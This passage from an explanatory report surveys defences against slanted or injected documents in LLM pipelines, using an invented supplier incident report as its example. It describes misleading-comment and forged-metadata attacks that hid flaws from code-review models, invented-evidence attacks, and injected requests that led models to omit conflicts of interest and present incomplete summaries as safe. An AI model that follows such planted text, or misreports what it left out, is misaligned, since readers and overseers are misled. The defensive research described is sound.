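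After up to five rounds of refinement against each defence, the attack hid the following shares of the flaws that each detector had originally found:

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Distrust comments and judge code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Separate analysis without comments | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

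Wu and Nita-Rotaru conclude that isolation protects much better than instructions. Their results clearly support this for OpenVul and VulnLLM-R, but isolation made little difference for VulTrial, and the plain instruction did slightly better for Vul-RAG. They attribute the exceptions to later stages, which can remove the benefit of isolation by discarding the isolated analysis. VulTrial's agents are designed to challenge earlier conclusions, and they used the false comment to reject the analysis. Vul-RAG ran a new search for similar vulnerabilities, and the results could override the analysis.

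The detectors' explanations show how the instructions failed. They often cited the policy and described the comment as untrusted, but then continued to reason about the comment. OpenVul and VulTrial later restated the comment's claim as fact. VulnLLM-R produced longer reasoning about whether the comment was justified and ended up accepting it.

A fourth defence used another model to delete any comment that the visible code could not confirm. Only 0.4% to 2.8% of the attack comments got past this filter. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the table, because they count comments that survived the filter rather than flaws that the detector missed. The test was also easier, because the attacker had no chance to revise comments after the filter caught them. ALIBI builds its comments around claims that the detector can't check, which is the kind of comment the filter was meant to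 delete.

The filter has a drawback that this experiment could not measure, because every program in the benchmark was vulnerable. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected the simpler option of deleting all comments because earlier research had found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. But the comments that the filter deletes may be the most useful ones. For example, a true comment that another function always checks a pointer gives the reviewer information that is missing from the code under review.

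This problem is much worse with an incident report. The model can't confirm from the report itself that the folder was open for six hours, that there were 41 unexplained downloads or that the supplier restored the setting at 08:20. A filter that deleted every unverifiable claim would leave almost nothing to summarise.

### Rewriting in neutral words

A rewriter is meant to remove a document's slant while keeping its facts. In 2023, Weston and Sukhbaatar proposed System 2 Attention, in which the model first rewrites its context without the opinions and irrelevant material, then answers from the new version. This made answers more accurate when the prompt included a misleading opinion, but it helped less when the original text also stayed in the context.

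In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, in 520 versions that varied the person's race and gender. They also put each decision to a fresh copy of the model that wasn't told the person's race or gender. They recorded each answer as the log odds of "yes", ln[P(yes)/P(no)], and measured how far it was from the fresh copy's answer.

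| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The original, then a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 means that the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of about 3.8. A fresh copy that receives only the redacted text has a distance of zero by construction. In the last row, the researchers wrote a perfect redaction themselves, presented it as the model's own work, and told the model to consider only that version. The answers no longer showed a significant racial or gender bias, but they were further from the blind answers than if the researchers had done nothing. A pipeline that uses rewriting should therefore send only the rewritten text to a fresh context.

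The models were less thorough when they had to do the redacting themselves. Christian and Mazor let them send a question to a fresh copy of themselves. Under the two instructions in the table, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% and 18% of these questions, and Qwen in 78% and 65%. A simple program could find every gendered pronoun, because there are only a few. Slanted wording can't be listed in the same way, because whether a word is slanted depends on what it describes. "Brief" is an accurate description of the engineer's note but a slanted one of six hours of exposure.

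The rewriter also has to read the original, so the supplier can try to influence it. A request for discretion about the downloads could lead the rewriter to omit them, and the next model would then receive a calm document that mentions neither the downloads nor the request. The rewriter may also add a slant, as the summarisers did when they changed the sentiment of ordinary reviews and interviews. Its advantage is that it only has to restate the facts, not decide whether the incident deserves an investigation.

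*Proactive Defense* (2025) uses one agent to list the fallacies in a text and another to correct them while keeping all the information. The second agent also draws on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weakened argument helps people resist a stronger one later, so its version may rebut arguments that someone might make. That could make the text more resistant to manipulation, but a rebuttal of the supplier's position would expose the model to a new slant.

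Matched pairs offer a direct way to test a rewriter. Let D₊ be the incident report with the reassuring opening, D₀ the report with the neutral one, and g the rewriter. The framing that survives is

P(investigate | g(D₀)) − P(investigate | g(D₊))

A value near zero is necessary but not sufficient, because a rewriter that deleted everything would produce one. The test must also count how many original facts remain in each rewritten version.

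### Showing the model the evidence itself

If the model can inspect what a document describes, it depends less on the author's description. In the forensic experiment, Breitinger and colleagues found that seeing the rhinoceros photographs led gemma-4-12b to dispute the planted note, but the attack still worked on the other model they tried. They tested only this one of their proposed defences, and the results show that access can help but not how often.

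If the model can see pictures, an attacker can also use text inside them to influence it. The human examiner may miss low-contrast text that the model reads.

Correct evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) gives examples in which a model had the right evidence and correctly rejected a false claim, then accepted a more persuasive wording of it. The new wording added no facts, but used changes such as repeating the misleading part or replacing a precise phrase with a vague one. These examples are selected successful attacks, so they don't show how often models fail, and a vaguer claim may also be less false than the original. Still, they suggest that a model can miss a contradiction between a claim and the evidence even when it has both.

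The form of the evidence also affects the model's judgement. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek-chat to judge 30 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. It judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs without help and in 11 with facts from their analyser. When they presented the same facts as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

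In the invoice example, the raw access log is the closest equivalent to the photographs. With the log, the model could count the unrecognised addresses and see the ninety-minute gap, so it would have more evidence to weigh against the word "minor". But the supplier also keeps the log. Fabricating 2,050 consistent entries is harder than choosing an adjective, and harder to excuse afterwards, so the log deserves more trust than the summary but less than a record kept by the customer.

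### Labels and independent sources

Provenance labels show the model who supplied a text and how it has been altered since. A useful label on the customer's stored note might read "Summary of the supplier's own report; no independent assessment." The pipeline has to write this label and keep it somewhere the supplier can't edit, because an attacker can imitate a trusted field inside a document.

Even a genuine label may not change much. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested labels in a simulated network where a fabricator spread false beliefs among honest agents. Marking every original page on the simulated web as official lowered the honest agents' acceptance of the false beliefs only from 84.4% to 83.4%. A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence lowered it to 79.7%. Articles that refuted the false belief worked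 better than these general precautions, but no defence removed the beliefs entirely.

The labels in that experiment marked only the honest pages, so an agent had to infer that a missing label was a reason for doubt. A warning on the doubtful text itself might work better. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with labels on false answers gives some support for this, since models adopted the answers much less often when the outer label was "Example". Neither experiment involved searching a company's records, so the effect of a label like the one on the stored note remains uncertain.

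Software can also use provenance to filter documents before the model reads them. If three of the five documents a search returns derive from the supplier's report, the pipeline can keep one and replace the other two with different sources, such as the customer's own network logs or a complaint from another company.

This can matter even when the search has already found an independent source. Earlier, the risk officer started with odds of 1 to 4 that the incident was harmless, and the supplier's report multiplied them by three. Suppose an outside researcher then finds some of the invoices for sale, which is ten times as likely after a harmful incident as after a harmless one. If the supplier's report counts once, the odds are

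(1/4) × 3 × (1/10) = 3/40, or a 7% chance that the incident was harmless

If the risk officer mistakes three summaries of the report for independent accounts, the odds are

(1/4) × 3³ × (1/10) = 27/40, or a 40% chance

In the second case, the copies hide most of the effect of the outside finding.

A rule of one document per source works only if the pipeline can tell which sources are separate. A supplier that publishes under four names could fill four of the five places. The rule can also exclude good evidence, since a supplier's second report may correct its first. It can also give an anonymous complaint the same weight as the customer's own logs, so the pipeline needs to assess reliability as well as variety.

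### What remains of the slant

Suppose the pipeline applies redaction and neutral rewriting to the incident report. The fourth row of the table adds a new invented detail, that the invoices contained no bank details.

| The supplier writes | After redaction | After neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| "A minor configuration matter, now closed" | "A configuration matter" | "A configuration error, which the supplier rates as minor and has closed" |
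| "Briefly reachable" | "Reachable" | "Reachable from 02:20 to 08:20" |
| "98% of downloads came from known addresses" | No change | "2,009 downloads came from known addresses and 41 did not" |
| "Minor, because the invoices contained no bank details" | Nothing | "The supplier rates this as minor because, it says, the invoices contained no bank details" |
| Nothing about the missing logs | Nothing | Nothing |

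Rewriting does better than redaction on the first two rows. It attributes the verdict to the supplier instead of hiding it, which matters if the risk officer wants to know what the supplier thinks. It also replaces a vague word with the times, but only because they appear elsewhere in the report.

The third and fourth rows are harder because the slant and the evidence are in the same words. Both percentages are true, and even a rewriter that gives both numbers has to put one first. The absence of bank details is a real reason for less concern, so redacting the whole sentence makes the model's judgement worse if the claim is true. A cautious rewriter keeps the reason and its source, and with them most of the sentence's persuasive force.

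Neither method can address the last row. *RCMN* (2026), a taxonomy of misleading public discourse, defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the relevant evidence and context warrant. By that definition, a message can mislead through omission or selective presentation even if every statement in it is true. A rewriter that sees only the message cannot measure this distance because it lacks the other evidence.

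Let D(s) be the report that the supplier writes after an incident s, and let g be any method of redacting or rewriting it. Suppose the logs are complete after a harmless incident and have a gap after a harmful one, and the supplier leaves the logs out of its report both times. If the two reports are otherwise the same,

D(harmless) = D(harmful), so g(D(harmless)) = g(D(harmful))

However good the rewriter is, the next model receives the same text in both cases. Only information from outside the report can distinguish them.

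The customer could obtain some of that information by specifying in its contract which facts every incident report must contain, such as the length of the exposure, the number of unrecognised downloads, any gaps in the logs and the names of everyone the supplier has informed. The supplier would then have to disclose any gaps in the logs, leave that field visibly blank or write something false that an auditor could later check. It could still leave out anything the customer had not thought to ask about.

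## Defences that change the question, the model or the check on its answer

Redaction and rewriting will leave some of the supplier's slant in the text the model reads. The developer can warn the model about the slant, ask a different question, use a model trained to resist framing, or check the answer before anyone relies on it. A warning is the easiest to add because it takes only a few sentences in the system prompt.

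### Warning the model

PR-Agent, an open-source code-review tool, already tells its model that commit messages and descriptions may be unreliable, but leaves them in the prompt. Shahriar and colleagues tested two such warnings against their forged metadata, with all three cues present. The short warning told the model to judge only the code's logic and ignore all metadata. The long one listed the places where a contributor can write, explained that the contributor had also submitted the code, and told the model not to rely on claims about earlier reviews, passed checks, reputation or urgency.

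These are the shares of previously detected vulnerabilities that the attack hid:

| Model | No warning | Short warning | Long warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
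| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |

The long warning worked well for Gemini and GPT, but the attack still hid at least 39% of the detected flaws from every open model. Both warnings made the attack more successful against Claude, and Shahriar and colleagues don't explain why. An instruction to rely only on the code may have made Claude report flaws only when the evidence was clearer, but nobody has tested this.

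Even the good results may overstate how well the warnings work, because the measure covers only vulnerable code. A warning that made a model call all code vulnerable would also appear to work. In the earlier neutral test, GPT 5.2 called 86% of the secure C/C++ samples vulnerable, and the researchers did not report how the warnings affected that rate.

Warnings from the user have also worked poorly. Yang and colleagues tried a warning prefix and a hardened system prompt against GHOST-WRITER, their attack that uses invented evidence. The hardened prompt helped slightly, but the model still accepted well-disguised claims.

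In Phan's study, other warnings backfired besides the request to "summarize safely". ChatGPT 5 Thinking mini flagged the suspicious request, then recommended leaving out the conflicts of interest unless the user asked for them. Some models treated the user's warning as the real injection. Two ChatGPT models presented incomplete summaries as safe. This could be worse than saying nothing, because a reader who thinks the model has dealt with the threat has less reason to open the paper.

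Stronger warnings did not reliably help. On one paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Preview did worse as the warnings became stronger. It also refused the honest paper's legitimate request in one of two runs with the standard warning, but complied under the strongest warning. These results show what can go wrong, but there were too few runs to estimate failure rates.

### Asking whether a document can be trusted

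Phan got better results by changing the task to ask how trustworthy the paper was, without mentioning injection. His abstract reports that three models that had complied with the suppression request when summarising detected the manipulation in 39 of 40 runs. His counts for each model add up to 49 of 50 (20 of 20 for ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, 19 of 20 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 10 of 10 for Claude Haiku 4.5), but the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

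The weakest model he tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted the fabricated papers as trustworthy in all 11 runs. Its structured assessments gave them ratings such as "Moderately High Trustworthiness" and treated the section requesting suppression as a sign of responsible authorship. The original summary would have served a reader better, because it at least did not endorse the paper.

In Phan's explanation, the task changes how the model interprets the suppression request. The model can treat the request as guidance when summarising the paper, but treats it as evidence about the paper's authors when evaluating it. In one conversation, Haiku described the request as matching its own values while summarising, then called it a warning sign when asked about trustworthiness. ChatGPT 5.2 Instant left out the conflicts and then offered to write a critical appraisal, so it seems to have treated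 criticism as a separate task.

Yang and colleagues found a similar gap. GPT-5.4 usually supported the false claims when they attacked it, but when it judged GPT-4o's answers, it flagged 93% of those produced under attack and 11% of those produced without an attack. A model can apparently recognise a problem in a finished answer that it would not avoid when writing its own.

A sceptical question may instead simply make a model more willing to report problems, as happened in the code experiments. Asking models to identify violations of security guidelines raised recall by 16 points on average over the neutral prompt, but Shahriar and colleagues' detailed results show that it also raised the false positive rate by about 20 points. Phan's models became suspicious, but they also disclosed facts they had previously left out. However, all 50 runs used fabricated papers, so they can't show how often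 the same question would make a model distrust a sound one.

The study was also small, exploratory and run through consumer apps. Its models could sometimes discover that a paper was fake by searching for it, but a search wouldn't help with a genuine incident report. In the main study, all 17 configurations accepted the stated authorship without checking it, except in one case where a model tried to verify it and made up an identification.

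Asking whether the supplier's report is trustworthy is not enough, because a model could correctly call it accurate and still accept that the incident was minor. The risk officer should also ask which facts support an investigation, which claims rest only on the supplier's word, and what information is missing. The officer should ask these questions in a fresh conversation, because an earlier summary can still influence the answers.

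### Correcting distorted summaries

Honest summarisers also change the tone and emphasis of documents, so a developer might try to correct that directly. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods, including some aimed at factual errors about recent news. The earlier version of their paper gives these results for Llama 3 8B on 1,000 Amazon reviews:

| Method | Coverage | Favoured early text | Changed the sentiment |
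|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Equal space for each third of the text | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjusting randomness while writing (Mirostat) | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffling the sentences | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Making negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Telling the model to avoid bias | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

Coverage is the average similarity between the summary and the three parts of the original. Every method improved coverage but also made the summaries favour early text more often. The only exception was Mirostat, which keeps the unpredictability of the wording near a target level, and which reduced that bias by 1.2 points in the small model Phi-3.

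For reviews, the best result was a fall in sentiment changes from 14.5% to 13.6%. A difference that small could easily be chance, especially because the model that labelled the sentiment made mistakes. For broadcast interviews, telling the model to avoid bias also reduced sentiment changes by 0.9 points, from 21.9% to 21.0%.

The method with the best sentiment score could also help the supplier. If the summariser is less likely to use negative words, it may avoid "serious" or "unexplained" when those are the right words. A low rate of sentiment change isn't desirable if the original is slanted, because a summary that repeats the supplier's reassuring tone would get a perfect score.

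Giving each third of the report equal space looks more useful here, because it forces the summariser to cover the later pages, where the supplier may have put the downloads. The improvement in coverage supports this, but it doesn't show that the summaries kept the most important facts, since a summary could give a third of its space to the last part of the report and still omit the 41 downloads.

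### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give some instructions priority over others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then any in documents or tool outputs. Some training examples put these levels in conflict, and the model learns to follow the higher one. It can still follow a lower-level instruction that is compatible with what the developer and user want.

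Suppose the risk officer asks for all the important facts and the supplier's report contains an instruction to omit the downloads. The two instructions conflict, and a model trained this way should follow the officer's. If the report instead calls the incident "a minor configuration matter", there is no conflict to resolve, because an instruction hierarchy ranks people's authority to give instructions, not the reliability of their claims. The officer asked for an assessment of the report, so the model still has to decide how much weight to give the word "minor".

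Even an obvious instruction can influence a model that recognises it. Before summarising one of Phan's papers, Gemini 3 Flash Preview called the request an "instruction override" and a "jailbreak" in its reasoning. It then considered whether disclosing the conflicts could harm the researchers, and left the conflicts out of its summary. Phan argues that the model had adopted the request's reason as its own, so identifying the source of the instruction wasn't enough.

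Resistance to fixed attacks may also overstate the benefit of training. Phan cites a 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including defences that relied on training.

### Training for the same answer across framings

Consistency training is aimed more directly at framing. It teaches a model to give the same answer when an irrelevant part of its input changes. Let x be a neutral prompt and x′ the same prompt with a biasing cue. The model first answers x, giving y. Training then adjusts the model to make y more likely after x′, by reducing

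L = −log P(y | x′)

For the invoice case, a developer could train the model on thousands of invented incident reports, each written once with a neutral opening and once with a reassuring one. The training would teach the model to give the same answer to both versions as it originally gave to the neutral one.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo against one kind of bias reduced biased reasoning of that kind by 86% on new tasks, and reduced other kinds that the training had not covered by 37% on average. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this method, which matches the model's answers to the two prompts, with one that makes its internal activations similar. The two methods reduced sycophancy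 in Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally, but matching the answers worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.

These results are promising, but the cues were of other kinds, such as a user's suggested answer or text wrapped around a harmful request, so the results don't show how well the training would work on a slanted third-party report. The weaker effect on unfamiliar biases also suggests that attackers could look for a kind of framing that the training didn't cover.

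Shahriar and colleagues recommend developing training that makes a model's verdict independent of the text around the code. This would suit the forged metadata in their study, but the method provides no way to determine whether a difference between two prompts is irrelevant. If one report cites a clean scan by the customer's own analyser and the other cites none, the model should give them different weight. A developer who trained the model to treat them the same would be teaching it to ignore evidence.

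Consistency also doesn't make the neutral answer right. In the earlier code experiment, GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly every file, whether patched or not. Perfect consistency training would stop the claim that the code was clean from changing the model's verdicts, but the model would still flag nearly every file.

### Classifiers that read the answer

A classifier is a separate model that sorts text into categories, such as safe and unsafe. Yang and colleagues tested several on answers produced under their attack. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, and GPT-4o with a detection prompt were usually right when they flagged an answer, but each missed at least 45% of the answers produced under attack.

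They did better with gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text violates it. Their policy described the signs of their own attack. They wrote it for their dataset of misleading statements, and it also worked on two others without changes:

| Dataset | Attacked answers flagged | Ordinary answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Their own misleading statements | 80.5% | 1.4% |
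| BBQ (social bias) | 76.8% | 2.1% |
| ToxiGen (statements about minority groups) | 72.3% | 3.5% |

Each check took about 0.45 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent.

How far the classifier's alarms can be trusted at a false positive rate of 1.4% depends on how common attacks are. If 50 of 1,000 answers come from attacks, the classifier would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 13 ordinary answers, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be correct. If only one answer in 1,000 comes from an attack, about 5% of its alarms would be correct. Both figures assume that real answers resemble the ones in the test.

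That assumption is doubtful for incident reports. The classifier examines the answer, not the document, and many answers in the test defended stereotypes or medical falsehoods. "The supplier had a minor configuration error, which it has fixed" looks like an ordinary business summary, with no sign that the model left out 41 downloads. The researchers also wrote the policy for an attack they already knew. The detection rates don't show what would happen if an attacker revised the text until the classifier approved it.

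### Comparing three versions of one document

Paired testing looks for the effect of framing instead of its appearance. The pipeline gives the model several versions of a document with the same facts and checks whether its verdict changes. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Have a separate model write a neutral version of the document and one with the opposite slant, keeping all the facts.
2. Check that the dates, figures and sources match in all three versions.
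3. Ask a fresh copy of the judging model whether to investigate, ten times for each version.
4. Let p_D, p_N and p_R be the shares of "yes" answers for the original, neutral and reversed versions.
5. Flag the document if the largest share exceeds the smallest by at least 0.5.

The reversed version of the supplier's report might open, "This report records a serious exposure of customer invoices, with important questions unanswered." If the model recommends an investigation in two of ten runs with the original opening, eight of ten with the neutral one and nine of ten with the reversed one, the largest difference between these rates is 0.7 and the pipeline flags the report.

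The repeated runs are necessary because models don't always give the same answer. But ten runs leave a lot of noise. Suppose the evidence is finely balanced and the model has a 50% chance of answering "yes" to each version, so the framing has no effect. The largest and smallest shares of "yes" answers would still differ by at least 0.5 in about 10% of tests. More runs would reduce these false alarms, but the method already needs 30 judgements and two rewrites for each document.

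The three shares also help to explain why the verdicts differ. If the original's share differs from the neutral version's, the original's wording probably influenced the verdict. If those two shares agree and only the reversed version's differs, the model is sensitive to framing, but the original may be honest. An honest report about a borderline incident could easily trigger this kind of alarm, and so could a rewrite that added or lost a fact if the check in step 2 missed the change.

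Suppose a company tests 1,000 documents, of which 50 contain harmful framing. The test flags 60% of the framed documents and 8% of the honest ones. These rates are invented for the example.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Honest | 76 | 874 | 950 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

Only 28% of the alarms are correct, even though the test is much more likely to flag a framed document than an honest one. In general, if π is the share of documents that are framed, s the share of those that the test flags, and f its false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

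πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

To make half the alarms correct without losing any detections, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 8% to about 3.2%. If only 1% of the documents were framed, the original test would produce about six correct alarms and 79 false ones.

An alarm should therefore send a document to a person, not automatically reject it. Passing the test isn't proof of honesty either, since 20 framed documents pass. Some attacks would also make all three verdicts wrong in the same way:

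| What the supplier does | Original | Neutral | Reversed | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the incident minor | No investigation | Investigate | Investigate | Yes |
| Invents a convincing outside review | No investigation | No investigation | No investigation | No |
| Leaves out the downloads and the missing logs | No investigation | No investigation | No investigation | No |

These are examples of how the attacks could work, not test results. In the second case, the rewriter treats the invented review as a fact and keeps it in every version. In the third, it can't restore what the supplier left out. The verdicts would also agree if the judging model always recommended no investigation, or if it missed the same problems as the rewriter.

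The test could still make an attack harder, because a supplier that can no longer rely on the word "minor" would have to invent or conceal evidence.

### What a human reviewer needs to see

A person who reads only the summary may be unable to notice what is wrong with it. The purchase experiment by Alessa and colleagues measured what people would buy, not whether they noticed the distortion, so it doesn't show whether this is true. The researchers acknowledged that the stakes were low, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They warned that the effects could be more extreme for healthcare documents or school admissions, though they did not test either.

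People can recognise slant when they know what to look for. Yang and colleagues asked 20 participants to rate how strongly 30 answers supported particular views, and their ratings correlated closely with GPT-4o's (0.955). But a manager reading a routine summary, unlike these raters, doesn't know which view an attacker might have planted.

The answers themselves may offer few clues. In Yang and colleagues' analysis of answers on 20 topics, those produced by GHOST-WRITER attributed the planted claim to an outside source only 5% of the time and included caveats 10% of the time, compared with 70% and 55% for text from PoisonedRAG, the earlier attack on searchable collections. GHOST-WRITER's answers mostly lacked phrases such as "according to the supplier", which give the reader a reason to ask for another source.

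Showing the reviewer the model's reasoning may not solve this. Phan cites research in which signs of certainty in a model's reasoning increased people's trust regardless of the reasoning's quality. He did not measure trust himself, but some of the models he tested wrote long security assessments and still reached the wrong conclusion. A reviewer could easily mistake such an assessment for a careful check.

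The risk officer would get more help from the original evidence beside the summary:

| In the summary | What the officer should see beside it |
|---|---|
| "A minor configuration error" | The supplier's opening sentence, marked as its opinion |
| "The matter is closed" | A note that the supplier closed its own ticket and the customer has made no assessment |
| No mention of the logs | A fixed field for gaps in the logs, with the relevant passage or "not stated" |

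The fixed field matters most, because links from the summary to the report don't direct the reader to anything the summary leaves out. The officer should also record a view of the facts before seeing the model's recommendation, which could otherwise anchor their judgement. If paired testing flagged the report, the officer needs to see all three versions and their verdicts, since a warning alone wouldn't show whether the problem was the supplier's wording or a faulty rewrite.

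At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 106 flagged documents in the example would take 26.5 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. The company should also review a random sample of the documents that passed. A sample of 100 would contain about two of the 20 missed attacks, which is too few to estimate precisely how many attacks the test misses but might reveal a kind of framing that it doesn't catch.

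The company can also test its reviewers by mixing summaries it knows are slanted into their ordinary work, along with accurate summaries of similar incidents, and counting how many of each they question. The accurate ones would show whether a reviewer can tell the two apart or questions everything.
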